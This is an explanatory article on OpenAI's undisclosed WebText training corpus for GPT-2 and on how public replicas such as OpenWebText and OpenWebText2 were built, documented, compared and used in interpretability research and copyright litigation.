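# WebText and OpenWebText: studying GPT-2 without its training data

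## What was WebText, and what has OpenAI disclosed about it?

WebText is the collection of roughly 8 million web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, a family of language models that it announced in February 2019. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI had published the weights of all the GPT-2 models by the end of 2019, but it never published WebText. GPT-2 has become one of the standard subjects of interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, so a good deal of the field's research is on a model whose training data nobody outside OpenAI can read. Researchers commonly substitute OpenWebText, a public replica that Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built in 2019 from OpenAI's short description.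 How much the substitution matters depends on the research question and on how much OpenAI disclosed about WebText.

### GPT-2 and some vocabulary

The paper that introduced the models, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes of one design: 117 million weights in 12 layers, 345 million in 24, 762 million in 36, and 1,542 million in 48. The paper calls only the largest one GPT-2, but the name is now used for all four. Later documentation, including the model card that Microsoft Azure distributes, lists the same 117-million-weight model as having 124 million.

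That smallest version, usually called GPT-2 small, is popular in interpretability research mostly because it is convenient. OpenAI released it first. It runs on an ordinary laptop, so a researcher can record its internal state over millions of words with little compute, and it still writes English well enough to have behaviour worth explaining. Its training was also simple, with one corpus, one objective and no later round of instruction or feedback. After a few groups had built tools and results around its weights, other groups had another reason to use it.

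GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and it can take in at most 1,024 of them at once. For a text of N tokens s₁, …, s_N, its loss is the average negative log probability that it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Loss (L) is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm, and lower is better. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely options. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues reported a perplexity of 37.50 for the smallest model and 17.48 for the largest, or losses of about 3.62 and 2.86 nats. These figures are per word. Perplexities per token are lower on the same text, and the two are easy to confuse.

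While GPT-2 small processes a token, each layer passes on a list of 768 numbers, called the model's activations. A feature is a direction in that 768-dimensional space that responds to a recognisable property of the text. Interpretability researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Someone then has to read examples of text to learn what a feature responds to. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists one from GPT-2 small whose strongest examples are nearly all web addresses, including links to the Huffington Post, YouTube, Twitch and a federal court.

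### The recipe

OpenAI wanted a large and varied corpus and was unhappy with the obvious source. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, is far bigger than WebText, but Radford and colleagues found much of its text unintelligible. Paying people to filter it would have cost too much. They let the users of Reddit, a link-sharing and discussion site, do the filtering. The procedure, as far as OpenAI has described it, went like this:

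1. Collect every link that points out of Reddit and that received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of users' approval. OpenAI took this as a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. It gives the total as 45 million links.
2. Skip certain subreddits, the topical forums that make up Reddit. OpenAI's model card for GPT-2, from November 2019, mentions a blocklist of forums with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content.
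3. Leave out links created after December 2017.
4. Extract the text from each page's HTML with a combination of two open-source programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which try to keep the body of an article and discard the menus and advertisements around it.
5. Remove duplicates, and apply what the paper calls "some heuristic based cleaning".
6. Remove all Wikipedia pages, because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia and the overlap would have muddied the evaluation. Remove non-English pages as well.

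The result was slightly over 8 million documents and 40 GB of text, or about 5,000 bytes per document. The language filter worked on whole pages, so bits of other languages remained in English pages. The paper prints several examples, including a news item that quotes a Canadian politician in French and then translates the quote.

The paper's figure of 45 million links is for WebText in general, while its figure of 8 million is for a "preliminary version" with a December 2017 cutoff, which was used to train the published models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many links went into the preliminary version, or how many pages each step removed, so the two figures don't establish that fewer than one link in five was kept.

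The GPT-2 paper describes no training data other than WebText and calls the models "WebText LMs" throughout. Wikipedia's *GPT-2* article has mistakenly stated that OpenAI also trained the model on BookCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 self-published novels that was the training set for the first GPT in 2018.

### What OpenAI kept back

The most important omission is the list of web addresses, which would let outsiders download the surviving pages and check whether a given page was in the set. Without it, anyone rebuilding WebText has to start again from Reddit. They also have to guess at each later step, because OpenAI withheld the subreddit blocklist, the cleaning rules, the method and threshold for detecting duplicates, and the way it combined the two extraction programs. The extraction method matters because one program can keep a caption, byline or comment thread that another drops,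 and that difference recurs on every page of a site.

OpenAI also has not published the order of the training documents or the number of training steps. The paper does give the batch size, 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, so each step covered about 524,000 tokens. Without the number of steps, outsiders can only estimate the total number of training tokens and how many times GPT-2 trained on each page. The paper adds only that all four models still underfit WebText and that their perplexity on held-out pages was still improving with more training.

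*OpenGPT-2* describes a 2019 attempt by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues to reproduce the largest GPT-2 model. They reported that they could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and that they had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 paper's authors about evaluation and model details, without success.

OpenAI held back the larger models because it feared misuse. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released only the smallest model at first. In May 2019 it released the 345-million-parameter version and called the policy "staged release", which was meant to give people time to study each model and discuss its effects before the next one came out. OpenAI knew that others could reproduce the work, but argued that the delay would limit how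 many did so at first. It released the largest model on November 5, 2019, according to Wikipedia.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement addressed the release of the data in one sentence: "We are not releasing the dataset, training code, or GPT-2 model weights." This sentence directly follows the concern about deceptive text, and OpenAI gave no separate reason there for withholding the dataset. The concern about misuse may have applied to the dataset too, since a public corpus would have made the model easier to copy. That explanation is much weaker after November 2019, when anyone could download the finished model but the data stayed private. Copyright is another possible reason, because WebText consists of other people's pages. There is slight support for this in the notes to the sample discussed below, where OpenAI gives an address for people who believe their work is in WebText and want it removed.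 This is still an inference, since the announcement does not give copyright as a reason.

### The pieces that are public

Apart from the recipe, OpenAI published a sample of WebText's documents and a list of the dataset's 1,000 most frequent domains, with a count for each.

The domain list is the only public record of the whole corpus. In it, nytimes.com ranks fifth, with 333,160 entries, a figure that The New York Times (2023) quoted when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and seattletimes.com ranks 221st. Researchers with a replica can use the list to check roughly whether the largest sources appear in about the right proportions. The list does not show which articles from a site were included, and it covers only the top 1,000 domains.

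The counts are hard to interpret because it is unclear what each entry represents. If the list counts documents in the final set of 8 million, the Times supplied about 4.2 percent of WebText. If it counts links among the 45 million, the share is about 0.7 percent. According to the same complaint, Times pages make up 1.23 percent of the sources in OpenWebText2, a public replica of WebText2, the expanded successor to WebText that OpenAI built for GPT-3. That figure is closer to the lower estimate, but it is weak evidence because WebText2 covers a longer period and the replica has its own filters.

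The second piece, the held-out WebText sample, is much more useful. OpenAI released it in May 2019 with a large collection of text generated by GPT-2, so that researchers could practise telling the two apart. It contains about 260,000 documents in three files, one of 250,000 and two of 5,000. GPT-2 was not trained on these documents. According to OpenAI's notes to the files, they come from the WebText test set, while the models learned from the training set. The large file has "train" in its name because it was meant for training a detector of machine-written text. The May 2019 announcement is also easy to misread, since it describes the release as "a subset of the WebText corpus used to train GPT-2".

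This is consistent with the paper, in which Radford and colleagues describe holding out 5 percent of WebText to tune the learning rate. Five percent of 8 million documents is about 400,000, so the public sample could be a little over half of the held-out set. OpenAI has not said whether the sample came from that set or how it chose the documents.

The sample has one known distortion, in document length. Gokaslan and colleagues found no documents under 40 tokens or over 1,024. GPT-2 can read at most 1,024 tokens at once, which suggests that OpenAI prepared the sample to match the model's output. WebText itself cannot have had this upper limit. English web text averages about four and a half bytes per GPT-2 token, so WebText's average document of 5,000 bytes comes to about 1,100 tokens, more than the sample's maximum. OpenAI must have either cut long documents at 1,024 tokens or dropped them,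 and it doesn't say which in its notes.

If OpenAI shortened documents longer than 1,024 tokens to fit that limit, the sample represents the openings of WebText's pages fairly but underrepresents the later parts of long ones. If it dropped those documents, the sample largely lacks whole kinds of document, such as long magazine features and interview transcripts. If many documents in the sample's files are exactly 1,024 tokens long and end mid-sentence, OpenAI shortened them. The lower limit of 40 tokens may be one of WebText's unpublished cleaning rules, or it may apply only to the sample.

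The paper gives only a few exact facts about WebText's contents. *The Jungle Book* is in the dataset, so OpenAI had to change one of its benchmarks. The placeholder that some older datasets use for rare words occurs only 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes.

### Have the copyright suits brought out more?

More of WebText is most likely to become public through lawsuits, because publishers trying to prove copying have a strong reason to demand the data. So far, their public filings mostly repeat what OpenAI published in 2019. The New York Times based its 2023 account of WebText on the GPT-2 paper, the model card and the domain list. Its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) repeats the newspaper's rank in that list, its 333,160 entries and the figures from OpenWebText2. It also repeats the mistaken claim that OpenAI never released the trained GPT-2. According to the court opinion that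 FindLaw reproduces, The Intercept, another publisher, complained that OpenAI had been "fully secret" about the data behind GPT-4, so it relied on the company's disclosures about earlier models, including those about WebText, and on advice from a data scientist.

OpenAI's court filings have added little, partly because GPT-2 is not at issue in the main litigation. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed against a group of book authors, lists the models at issue, starting with GPT-3. Its one remark on the older data says that GPT-1 and GPT-2 were trained on self-published books and other online text. This is true of the two models together but easy to misread as a statement about GPT-2 alone. A companion brief against the news publishers, also titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*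 (2026), explains in general terms that OpenAI ran scripts that used heuristics to find and keep the main block of text on a page. The public version of that brief is partly redacted.

The Seattle Times and Newsday's newer *Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, does list GPT-2 among the models at issue, and it cites the domain list for the rank of seattletimes.com. It also describes the public sample as part of the training dataset, the misreading that OpenAI's own announcement encouraged. If GPT-2 stays in that case, the plaintiffs could ask to inspect WebText. The public might still never see the result, because courts often let companies keep such material sealed.

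The copyright litigation against OpenAI continues. Hendrix reported on November 11 in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the judge in the combined cases had yet to take up the central question of fair use. Patton reported in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) that an appeals court revived a separate suit by Raw Story and AlterNet on December 4. WebText itself has not become public. A copy of the Microsoft Azure model card from April 2026 still describes it as not publicly released, and the publishers who sued in September were still citing the 2019 fragments.

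### Three uses of a corpus

Whether it matters that WebText is unavailable depends on what a study needs a corpus for. The feature that responds to web addresses illustrates this, because one can ask three different questions about it.

To find out what makes the feature active, a researcher can run GPT-2 on a lot of text, see where the feature responds, and perhaps alter a web address to learn which part of it matters. The corpus is only a source of inputs here. The answer is a fact about the weights, which are public, and it holds for whatever text the researcher used. OpenWebText works well for this, as would any large body of English with links in it, though a poor choice of text might never activate the rarer features.

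Using OpenWebText to estimate how often the feature was active on GPT-2's training text requires its composition to be close to WebText's. If OpenAI's extraction programs removed bare links more thoroughly than Gokaslan and Cohen's did, a count on OpenWebText would be too high. Adding more OpenWebText wouldn't correct it, because a larger sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias. The held-out WebText sample is better for such questions because it went through OpenAI's own pipeline, though its size and 1,024-token ceiling limit what it can show.

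The hardest question is which documents gave GPT-2 the feature. Training turns a set of documents, in a particular order and from a particular random start, into a set of weights. This can be written as θ = A(D), where D is WebText and θ the weights. A document d caused something in GPT-2 if A(D without d) would have differed from A(D) in that respect. Even a replica that closely resembles D in every statistic can be of little use here, because the claim is about individual members of D. A page that is in OpenWebText but was never in WebText had no effect on GPT-2, however much it looks like the pages that did. The held-out sample is helpful for frequencies, but it doesn't help here either, because OpenAI kept those documents out of training.

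## How were OpenWebText and the other replicas built?

OpenWebText's value as a substitute for WebText depends partly on how its makers handled the steps OpenAI didn't describe. Gokaslan and Cohen built it in early 2019 to train their own copy of GPT-2. Both were then master's students in computer science at Brown University. In their announcement, *OpenWebText Corpus* (2019), they called the release a beta version and promised more code. *WebText Background*, by EleutherAI, a research group that later built a larger replica, listed the original code as unavailable. Outsiders therefore know the pipeline mostly from two short descriptions, the announcement and the account of OpenGPT-2.

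### From Reddit posts to 8,013,769 documents

Gokaslan and Cohen started with Pushshift, a continuously updated archive of Reddit posts and comments. They extracted the links from its submissions, the posts that open a Reddit discussion, and removed duplicates. They then filtered the links by score, but accounts of the threshold differ by one vote. Gokaslan and colleagues give it as "more than 3 up-votes", which literally means at least 4, while *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of offensive text in both corpora, gives it as 3 or more. The lower figure is more likely, because Gokaslan and colleagues introduce their rule with "As in WebText".

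They also dropped links to Wikipedia and to files that rarely contain usable text, such as videos, PDFs and style sheets. They shuffled the remaining links and divided them among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel. The Newspaper program extracted the text. They used fastText, a text classifier from Facebook, to find and discard pages that weren't in English. They then removed near-duplicates and finally documents under 128 tokens, which they had found to be less coherent.

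That left 8,013,769 documents and just under 40 GB of text, or about 4,960 bytes per document. A data-preparation readme in DagsHub's *openwebtext dataset* gives a total of about 9.04 billion tokens, or about 1,130 per document.

### How the near-duplicate filter works

The same news agency story can appear on dozens of sites, each with its own headline and footer, so a search for identical pages would miss most of the copies. Gokaslan and Cohen compared documents by their 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive items. They didn't specify whether the items were words or characters, but the examples here use words.

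The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "The council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge" has ten words and so six 5-grams. If another site changes "Tuesday" to "Monday", the only 5-gram that appears in both versions is "to close the old bridge". The two versions contain eleven distinct 5-grams in total, so their similarity is 1/11, or about 0.09. A single changed word has much less effect in a long document.

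Now take a 400-word article with 396 distinct 5-grams. A second site prints only its first 250 words (246 5-grams), and a third prints only its first 150 (146 5-grams). The similarities are:

- 246/396 = 0.62 between the full article and the 250-word version
- 146/396 = 0.37 between the full article and the 150-word version
- 146/246 = 0.59 between the two shortened versions

With a threshold of 0.5, the outcome depends on the order of processing. A program that keeps the full article first will drop the 250-word version and keep the 150-word one. If it keeps the 250-word version first, it will drop both of the others. According to the announcement, the pair removed "all documents" above the threshold, which presumably means that they kept one copy from each group but could mean that they kept none. Even if OpenAI had used 5-grams and a threshold of 0.5, the two filters could have kept different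 documents.

Comparing every pair would be far too slow, because 8 million documents make about 32 trillion pairs. *The Pile* (2021), which worked with larger corpora, estimated that a simple comparison of all its documents would have taken several hundred thousand years. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons by putting similar documents into the same bucket and comparing only documents that share a bucket.

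The usual method for text is MinHash. A hash function turns each 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same minimum only if they share the 5-gram with the smallest number in their combined set. Every 5-gram in that set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability of a match is J. Repeating this with other hash functions gives each document a short list of minimums.

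The program then splits each list into r groups of b numbers, and it treats two documents as possible duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) gives the probability of this as:

P = 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

With ten hash functions in five groups of two, the program flags the pair with similarity 0.62 about 91 percent of the time and the pair at 0.37 about 52 percent of the time. With 125 hash functions in 25 groups of five, the figures are 91 and 16 percent. More hash functions make the cutoff sharper, and comparing the flagged pairs exactly would remove the remaining false alarms. Gokaslan and Cohen did not report how many hash functions they used or whether they compared the flagged pairs exactly, so "0.5" only approximately describes what they removed.

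### The two recipes compared

| Step | WebText | OpenWebText | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of links | Links out of Reddit; OpenAI does not mention whether it included comments | Links in Reddit submissions, from Pushshift | Unknown |
| Score | At least 3 karma | Probably at least 3 | Matched, probably |
| Subreddit blocklist | Yes, unpublished | None described | Different |
| Period | Links up to December 2017 | Accounts disagree | Unknown |
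| File types | Not described | No videos, PDFs or style sheets | Unknown |
| Wikipedia | Removed | Removed | Matched |
| Text extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper only | Different |
| Language | English; method unpublished | English, by fastText | Unknown |
| Near-duplicates | Removed; method unpublished | Hashing on 5-grams, threshold 0.5 | Unknown |
| Other cleaning | Unpublished heuristics | None described, apart from minimum length | Unknown |
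| Minimum length | 40 tokens in the public sample | 128 tokens, counted differently | Different |
| Final size | Slightly over 8 million documents, 40 GB | 8,013,769 documents, 40 GB | Matched |

The match in size is weak evidence that the contents match. *RealToxicityPrompts*, which analysed both WebText and the replica, reports an overlap of only about 29 percent.

Sources disagree about the period OpenWebText covers, which matters for any study of recent events or names. EleutherAI's notes give December 2017 as the end of its coverage, the same as WebText's. *RealToxicityPrompts* describes the two periods as "different (but overlapping)". Gokaslan and Cohen gave no dates. Searching OpenWebText for events from 2018 would be a simple way to test whether its coverage extends past 2017, since a page that reports them is unlikely to have been on Reddit before then.

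Gokaslan and colleagues acknowledged the difference in minimum length in a list of errata. They could not use OpenAI's sample of WebText to set their cleaning rules because OpenAI published it after they had released OpenWebText, and OpenAI had not given them the details they asked for. They also noted that their 128-token minimum was not measured in the byte-pair tokens that GPT-2 reads. If the sample's minimum of 40 comes from WebText's own rules, OpenWebText lacks the shortest pages that GPT-2 trained on, such as brief news items and captions. One could estimate how much is missing by counting the short documents in the held-out WebText sample, but would have to guess how Gokaslan and Cohen counted tokens.

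Hugging Face, which hosts the corpus, lists the shortest text in the released file as 316 characters and the longest as about 100,000. Since 128 English words usually take up about 700 characters, the count probably included punctuation or other fragments, at least for some documents. The round upper figure suggests that a program in the pipeline cut off very long pages, although Gokaslan and colleagues set no maximum themselves.

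### Other replicas

Gokaslan and Cohen adapted a scraper by the GitHub user eukaryote31. shevisj's *OpenWebText*, which appears to be a copy of the same project, describes it as unfinished and thanks another user, jcpeterson, for the download code. jcpeterson's own scraper reads Pushshift's monthly files and by default keeps links with at least 3 karma, according to SourcePulse's summary, *openwebtext*. Because this scraper is a tool and not a fixed corpus, two people who run it in different months will get different text.

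jcpeterson also shared a ready-made list of links, which many people used instead of processing Reddit's archives themselves. The readme of a scraping library, in ecosyste.ms' *lazynlp*, describes about 23 million links from June 2015 to October 2018. Corpora built from this list leave out nearly everything that Reddit users posted in the site's first ten years and include ten months of links from after WebText's cutoff.

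Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, collected another dataset in 2019 for a separate attempt to copy the largest GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy reports using Newspaper without Dragnet, scraping newer links than OpenAI had, and discarding texts under about 20 tokens. For 70 percent of the training input, Leahy sampled only from documents of at least 512 tokens, so the model was trained on a different mix of text from the one in the files. Even a perfect copy of WebText's documents would therefore not fully show what GPT-2 was trained on unless OpenAI also disclosed how it sampled them.

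OpenWebText2 is the largest and best documented replica. EleutherAI made it mainly for the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of training text. OpenWebText2 covers Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020. EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication* explains that the group added up the scores of all submissions with the same link and kept links with a total of at least 3. This rule keeps a link posted twice with scores of 2 and 2 but drops one with scores of 5 and −4. A rule requiring a single submission to score at least 3 would do the opposite. OpenAI's paper doesn't specify which rule OpenAI used.

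EleutherAI extracted the text with Newspaper and removed near-duplicates with ten hash functions and a threshold of 0.5, which cut 28 percent of the documents. The filtered version has 17,103,059 documents and 65.86 GB of text. A raw version, with only repeated links removed, has 69,547,149 documents and 193.89 GB. These figures imply that about 24 million documents, roughly a third of the raw set, passed the score filter.

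OpenWebText2 is less like WebText in some respects, since it includes all languages and EleutherAI describes no minimum length. But each document comes with its web address, the subreddits where people posted it, and the scores and dates of the posts. A researcher could use these to select English pages from before 2018, or to test how much a subreddit blocklist changes the corpus. To do either with OpenWebText, they would first have to recover the same information.

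Gokaslan and Cohen, Leahy, and EleutherAI all used Newspaper to extract text. Gao and colleagues chose it partly to be consistent with OpenWebText. If a phrase is about equally common in all three corpora, that is weaker evidence about its frequency in WebText than three independent estimates would be, because Newspaper may have kept or dropped the phrase in the same way each time.

### One name, several datasets

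*Know thy corpus!* (Sharoff, 2020) analysed an "OpenWebText" of about 8.65 million texts and 8.7 billion words. That is about 640,000 more texts than Gokaslan and Cohen released, and their corpus has only about 7.2 billion words, assuming a typical 5.5 characters per word including the space. Sharoff links to jcpeterson's pipeline, and according to the *lazynlp* readme, jcpeterson's list should yield about 10 million pages and 50 GB before duplicates are removed. Sharoff's corpus fits that description much better than it fits Gokaslan and Cohen's release. The paper found an emphasis on current American politics, with Robert Mueller's investigation among the largest topics. This may partly reflect the later period of jcpeterson's links, so it cannot be taken as a measurement of Gokaslan and Cohen's corpus.

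Sharoff also states that RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, used the same data. *RoBERTa* (2019) credits the data to Gokaslan and Cohen and gives its size as 38 GB.

Such confusion is common. *CTRL* (2019), from the software company Salesforce, refers to "our collected OpenWebText data", which the researchers gathered with a modified version of jcpeterson's scraper. A later catalogue, *Transformer models* (2023), lists that data as OpenWebText2, which did not exist when CTRL came out. *Megatron-LM* (2019), from the chip maker NVIDIA, credits "OpenWebtext" to OpenAI's GPT-2 paper. NVIDIA's instructions on GitHub start from jcpeterson's links, and the company removed near-duplicates across several corpora at a threshold of 0.7. *ConvBERT* (2020) cites Gokaslan and Cohen but gives the size as 32 GB. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) mentions only in a footnote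 that it uses jcpeterson's version.

A citation alone therefore doesn't identify the data behind a result. The document count is a better check, and a link to the exact files is better still.

### What a new scrape cannot recover

A replica needs more than the code and the Reddit archives, because web pages change. *SemLink* (2026) distinguishes ordinary link rot, in which a page disappears and the server returns an error, from semantic drift, in which the link still works but leads to different content. The new content may be an advertisement for the vacant domain, a site's homepage or an error message that the server labels as a success.

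Link rot was already a problem in 2019. The *lazynlp* readme estimates that 40 to 60 percent of the links in jcpeterson's list were unusable, although the oldest were less than four years old. That figure includes pages that block scrapers. OpenAI may not have been able to download many of those pages either, so the share of WebText that had disappeared by then was probably smaller.

Semantic drift is harder to detect. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) tested pairs of claims and the web addresses cited for them. The addresses were dead in 11.0 percent of the pairs and failed in some other visible way in 36.4 percent. The remaining 52.6 percent returned the code for success, but only 40.5 percent of all pairs returned usable content, so nearly a quarter of the apparent successes did not. These were not Reddit links, so the exact rates may not apply to WebText, but a new scrape would have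 the same problem. Filters for length and duplication would catch many error pages, which tend to be short and alike, but not an article that its publisher had rewritten.

Gokaslan and Cohen downloaded their pages much closer to the time of OpenAI's download than anyone could now. They must have done so between February 2019, when OpenAI described WebText, and May, when it published the sample. If OpenAI downloaded its pages after its cutoff of December 2017, the two downloads were less than a year and a half apart. For a scrape made now, the gap would be close to eight years or more. A new project could use better extraction and duplicate removal and still end up further from WebText.

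The Reddit scores have also changed. People keep voting after an archive copies a post, so a link with 2 karma in one copy may have 3 in another. OpenAI has not disclosed when it read the scores. The Internet Archive may have old copies of some pages, but these can't show which version OpenAI downloaded or whether the page passed OpenAI's filters.

### Distribution and use today

OpenWebText was at first available only from Google Drive. In May 2020, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues deposited a 12.9 GB compressed copy on Zenodo, a research archive. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Help on using OpenWebText dataset* explains that Hugging Face's version had already been through the filters and that its script downloaded the data from Zenodo, which was more reliable than Google Drive. In late 2024, data files stored directly on Hugging Face, under Gokaslan's account, replaced the script.

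The Hugging Face copy contains only text. *RealToxicityPrompts* used web addresses that came with the corpus to find each page's domain and subreddits, so repeating that analysis requires more than the standard download. The copy also has no test set, so users have to hold out documents themselves.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"* dedicates the packaging of the corpus to the public domain, but not the underlying text, which Gokaslan and Cohen do not own. They promise to remove material from the next release if its owners make a legitimate request. The card still gives the original count of 8,013,769 documents, but Hugging Face marks its copy of OpenWebText2 as defunct because the source files are no longer available. Other copies of OpenWebText2 evidently survive, since *ZeroS* (2026) used it for training.

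According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, OpenWebText was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in a month. An undated aggregator page, *OpenWebText*, lists 72,481 downloads but gives no time period. Automated programs can download the same files many times, so neither figure shows how many people used the dataset.

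OpenWebText is also used in work unrelated to GPT-2. *RedPajama* (2024), which presents a large training dataset, scores web pages partly by how closely their word patterns resemble OpenWebText's. *CtrlDiff* (2025) uses OpenWebText for diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. *SOL* (2026), which compares collections of text statistically, also uses OpenWebText for diffusion models, but uses the held-out WebText sample for its GPT-2 experiments.

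## How closely does OpenWebText match WebText?

Similar methods can still produce different corpora, and outsiders have rarely been able to compare WebText and OpenWebText directly. Gehman and colleagues did so in *RealToxicityPrompts*, using a copy of WebText. In their acknowledgements, they thank OpenAI for access to GPT-3 but don't mention WebText. Most other evidence is indirect, and the most useful of it is how well GPT-2 predicts the text in OpenWebText.

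### Shared documents

The copy of WebText had no web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues had to match documents by their text. They turned each document into the set of its 5-character sequences, known as shingles. For example, "The council" begins with the shingles "The c", "he co" and "e cou". They used MinHash with 128 hash functions to find candidate pairs, computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair, and applied a threshold of 0.9. At least 2.3 million WebText documents, about 29 percent, had a match in OpenWebText.

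The true overlap is probably higher, because 0.9 is a demanding threshold when two programs have extracted the same page differently. Suppose both corpora contain an article, but one copy keeps a footer that adds 12 percent new shingles. The similarity is then

J = 1 / 1.12 = 0.893

and the pair doesn't count. Differences within the text matter even more. If k of an article's n shingles are different in the other copy, the two copies share n − k shingles out of n + k in total:

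J = (n − k) / (n + k)

This falls below 0.9 once k exceeds n/19, or about 5 percent of n. Changing a single character can alter five shingles, so differences in quotation marks or line breaks count toward that 5 percent. OpenAI combined two extraction programs while Gokaslan and Cohen used one, so many shared pages could differ by this much.

MinHash can also miss pairs that would have passed the exact check. Gehman and colleagues don't report how they grouped the 128 numbers. If they used eight groups of 16, the search would miss about 19 percent of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.9 and 1 percent of those at 0.95.

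Formatting can hide an overlap between datasets. In an extreme case, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) searched ten large corpora for identical documents and found none shared by S2ORC, a collection of academic papers, and peS2o, a cleaned-up version of the same collection, because the two datasets format the papers differently.

They also found that about half of OpenWebText's documents appear, character for character, in the Pile, which includes EleutherAI's OpenWebText2 as one of its 22 components. OpenWebText therefore has more confirmed documents in common with the Pile than with WebText, even though the WebText comparison allowed small differences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the matches presumably come from OpenWebText2, which used the same extraction program as OpenWebText. OpenWebText2 also has about twice as many documents as WebText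 and covers a longer period, so it had more chances to match. Still, the result suggests that 29 percent is not the overlap to expect from any two scrapes of Reddit's links.

A little under 30% of OpenWebText pages have a confirmed match in WebText. The rest include pages that were never in WebText and pages that were there in a different form, and nobody has measured how many there are of each. Even a match doesn't prove that both corpora downloaded the same URL, since two newspapers may print the same news agency story.

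The matches also revealed where on Reddit people had posted some of WebText's documents, which OpenAI had not published. Gehman and colleagues looked this up using the web addresses that came with OpenWebText's documents. At least 63,000 of the shared documents had appeared in forums that Reddit has since banned or quarantined (restricted access to). Users had posted at least 40,000 of WebText's documents to r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum, and 4,000 to r/WhiteRights, a banned one. At least 272,000 of the shared documents came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability.

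These counts also give some evidence about which subreddits were on OpenAI's unpublished blocklist. The 63,000 documents are about 2.7 percent of the overlap. In OpenWebText as a whole, which had no known blocklist, the equivalent share is 212,000 out of 8 million, or 2.6 percent. If OpenAI had blocked most of these forums, the share in the overlap should be clearly lower. Either the blocklist did not include most of them, or the same pages got into WebText through links in other forums.

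### Toxic content

Gehman and colleagues also scored both corpora with Perspective API, an automated service that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, defined as rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion. It gives separate scores for related qualities such as threats and profanity. The table shows the percentage of documents that scored at least 0.5 on each.

| Perspective label | WebText | OpenWebText |
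|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Profanity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Insult | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Sexual content | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Identity attack | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Threat | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Flirtation | 4.3% | 7.9% |

By this measure, WebText has twice as many toxic documents as OpenWebText. One would expect the opposite, since only OpenAI had a blocklist for offensive forums. However, OpenWebText has higher rates of identity attacks, threats and flirtation.

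The eight rates in the WebText column are oddly uniform, all between 4.1 and 5.0 percent, while OpenWebText's range from 1.4 to 7.9. Severe toxicity should be much rarer than toxicity, and in OpenWebText it is, but in WebText the two rates are almost the same. One possible explanation is that about 4 percent of WebText's documents scored above 0.5 on nearly every label. Those documents could be offensive, or they could be garbled text that the classifier scored wrongly, or there could have been a fault in the scoring process. If the text was garbled or the process faulty, WebText's real rate of toxicity could be lower than OpenWebText's. The researchers checked Perspective against their own judgments on 100 OpenWebText documents and agreed with it 88 percent of the time, but they report no such check for WebText.

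Such rates also depend heavily on the classifier and on the rule for applying it. Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in 16.47 percent of OpenWebText's documents, nearly eight times the Perspective figure and the highest rate among their ten corpora. They used a different classifier, ran it on each sentence, and counted a document as toxic if at least one sentence was. A search for words on a list of offensive terms gave 13.8 percent.

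The one-sentence rule is more likely to flag long documents. The median OpenWebText document has a reported 634 tokens, or roughly 30 sentences. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in every 200, the rule would flag 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14 percent, of harmless documents of that length. A comparison of WebText and OpenWebText therefore needs the same classifier, the same rule and documents of similar length. The Perspective comparison uses the same classifier and rule, but document lengths may differ because OpenWebText excludes short documents that WebText may have kept.

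### Size, language and sources

The two corpora are most alike in their broadest statistics, such as total size, average document length and language. Elazar and colleagues put the English share of OpenWebText's documents at 99.68 percent and found no exact duplicates. A small random sample of the words that appear only once in OpenWebText included words from 12 other languages, so fragments of foreign text got through its language filter, as they did in WebText.

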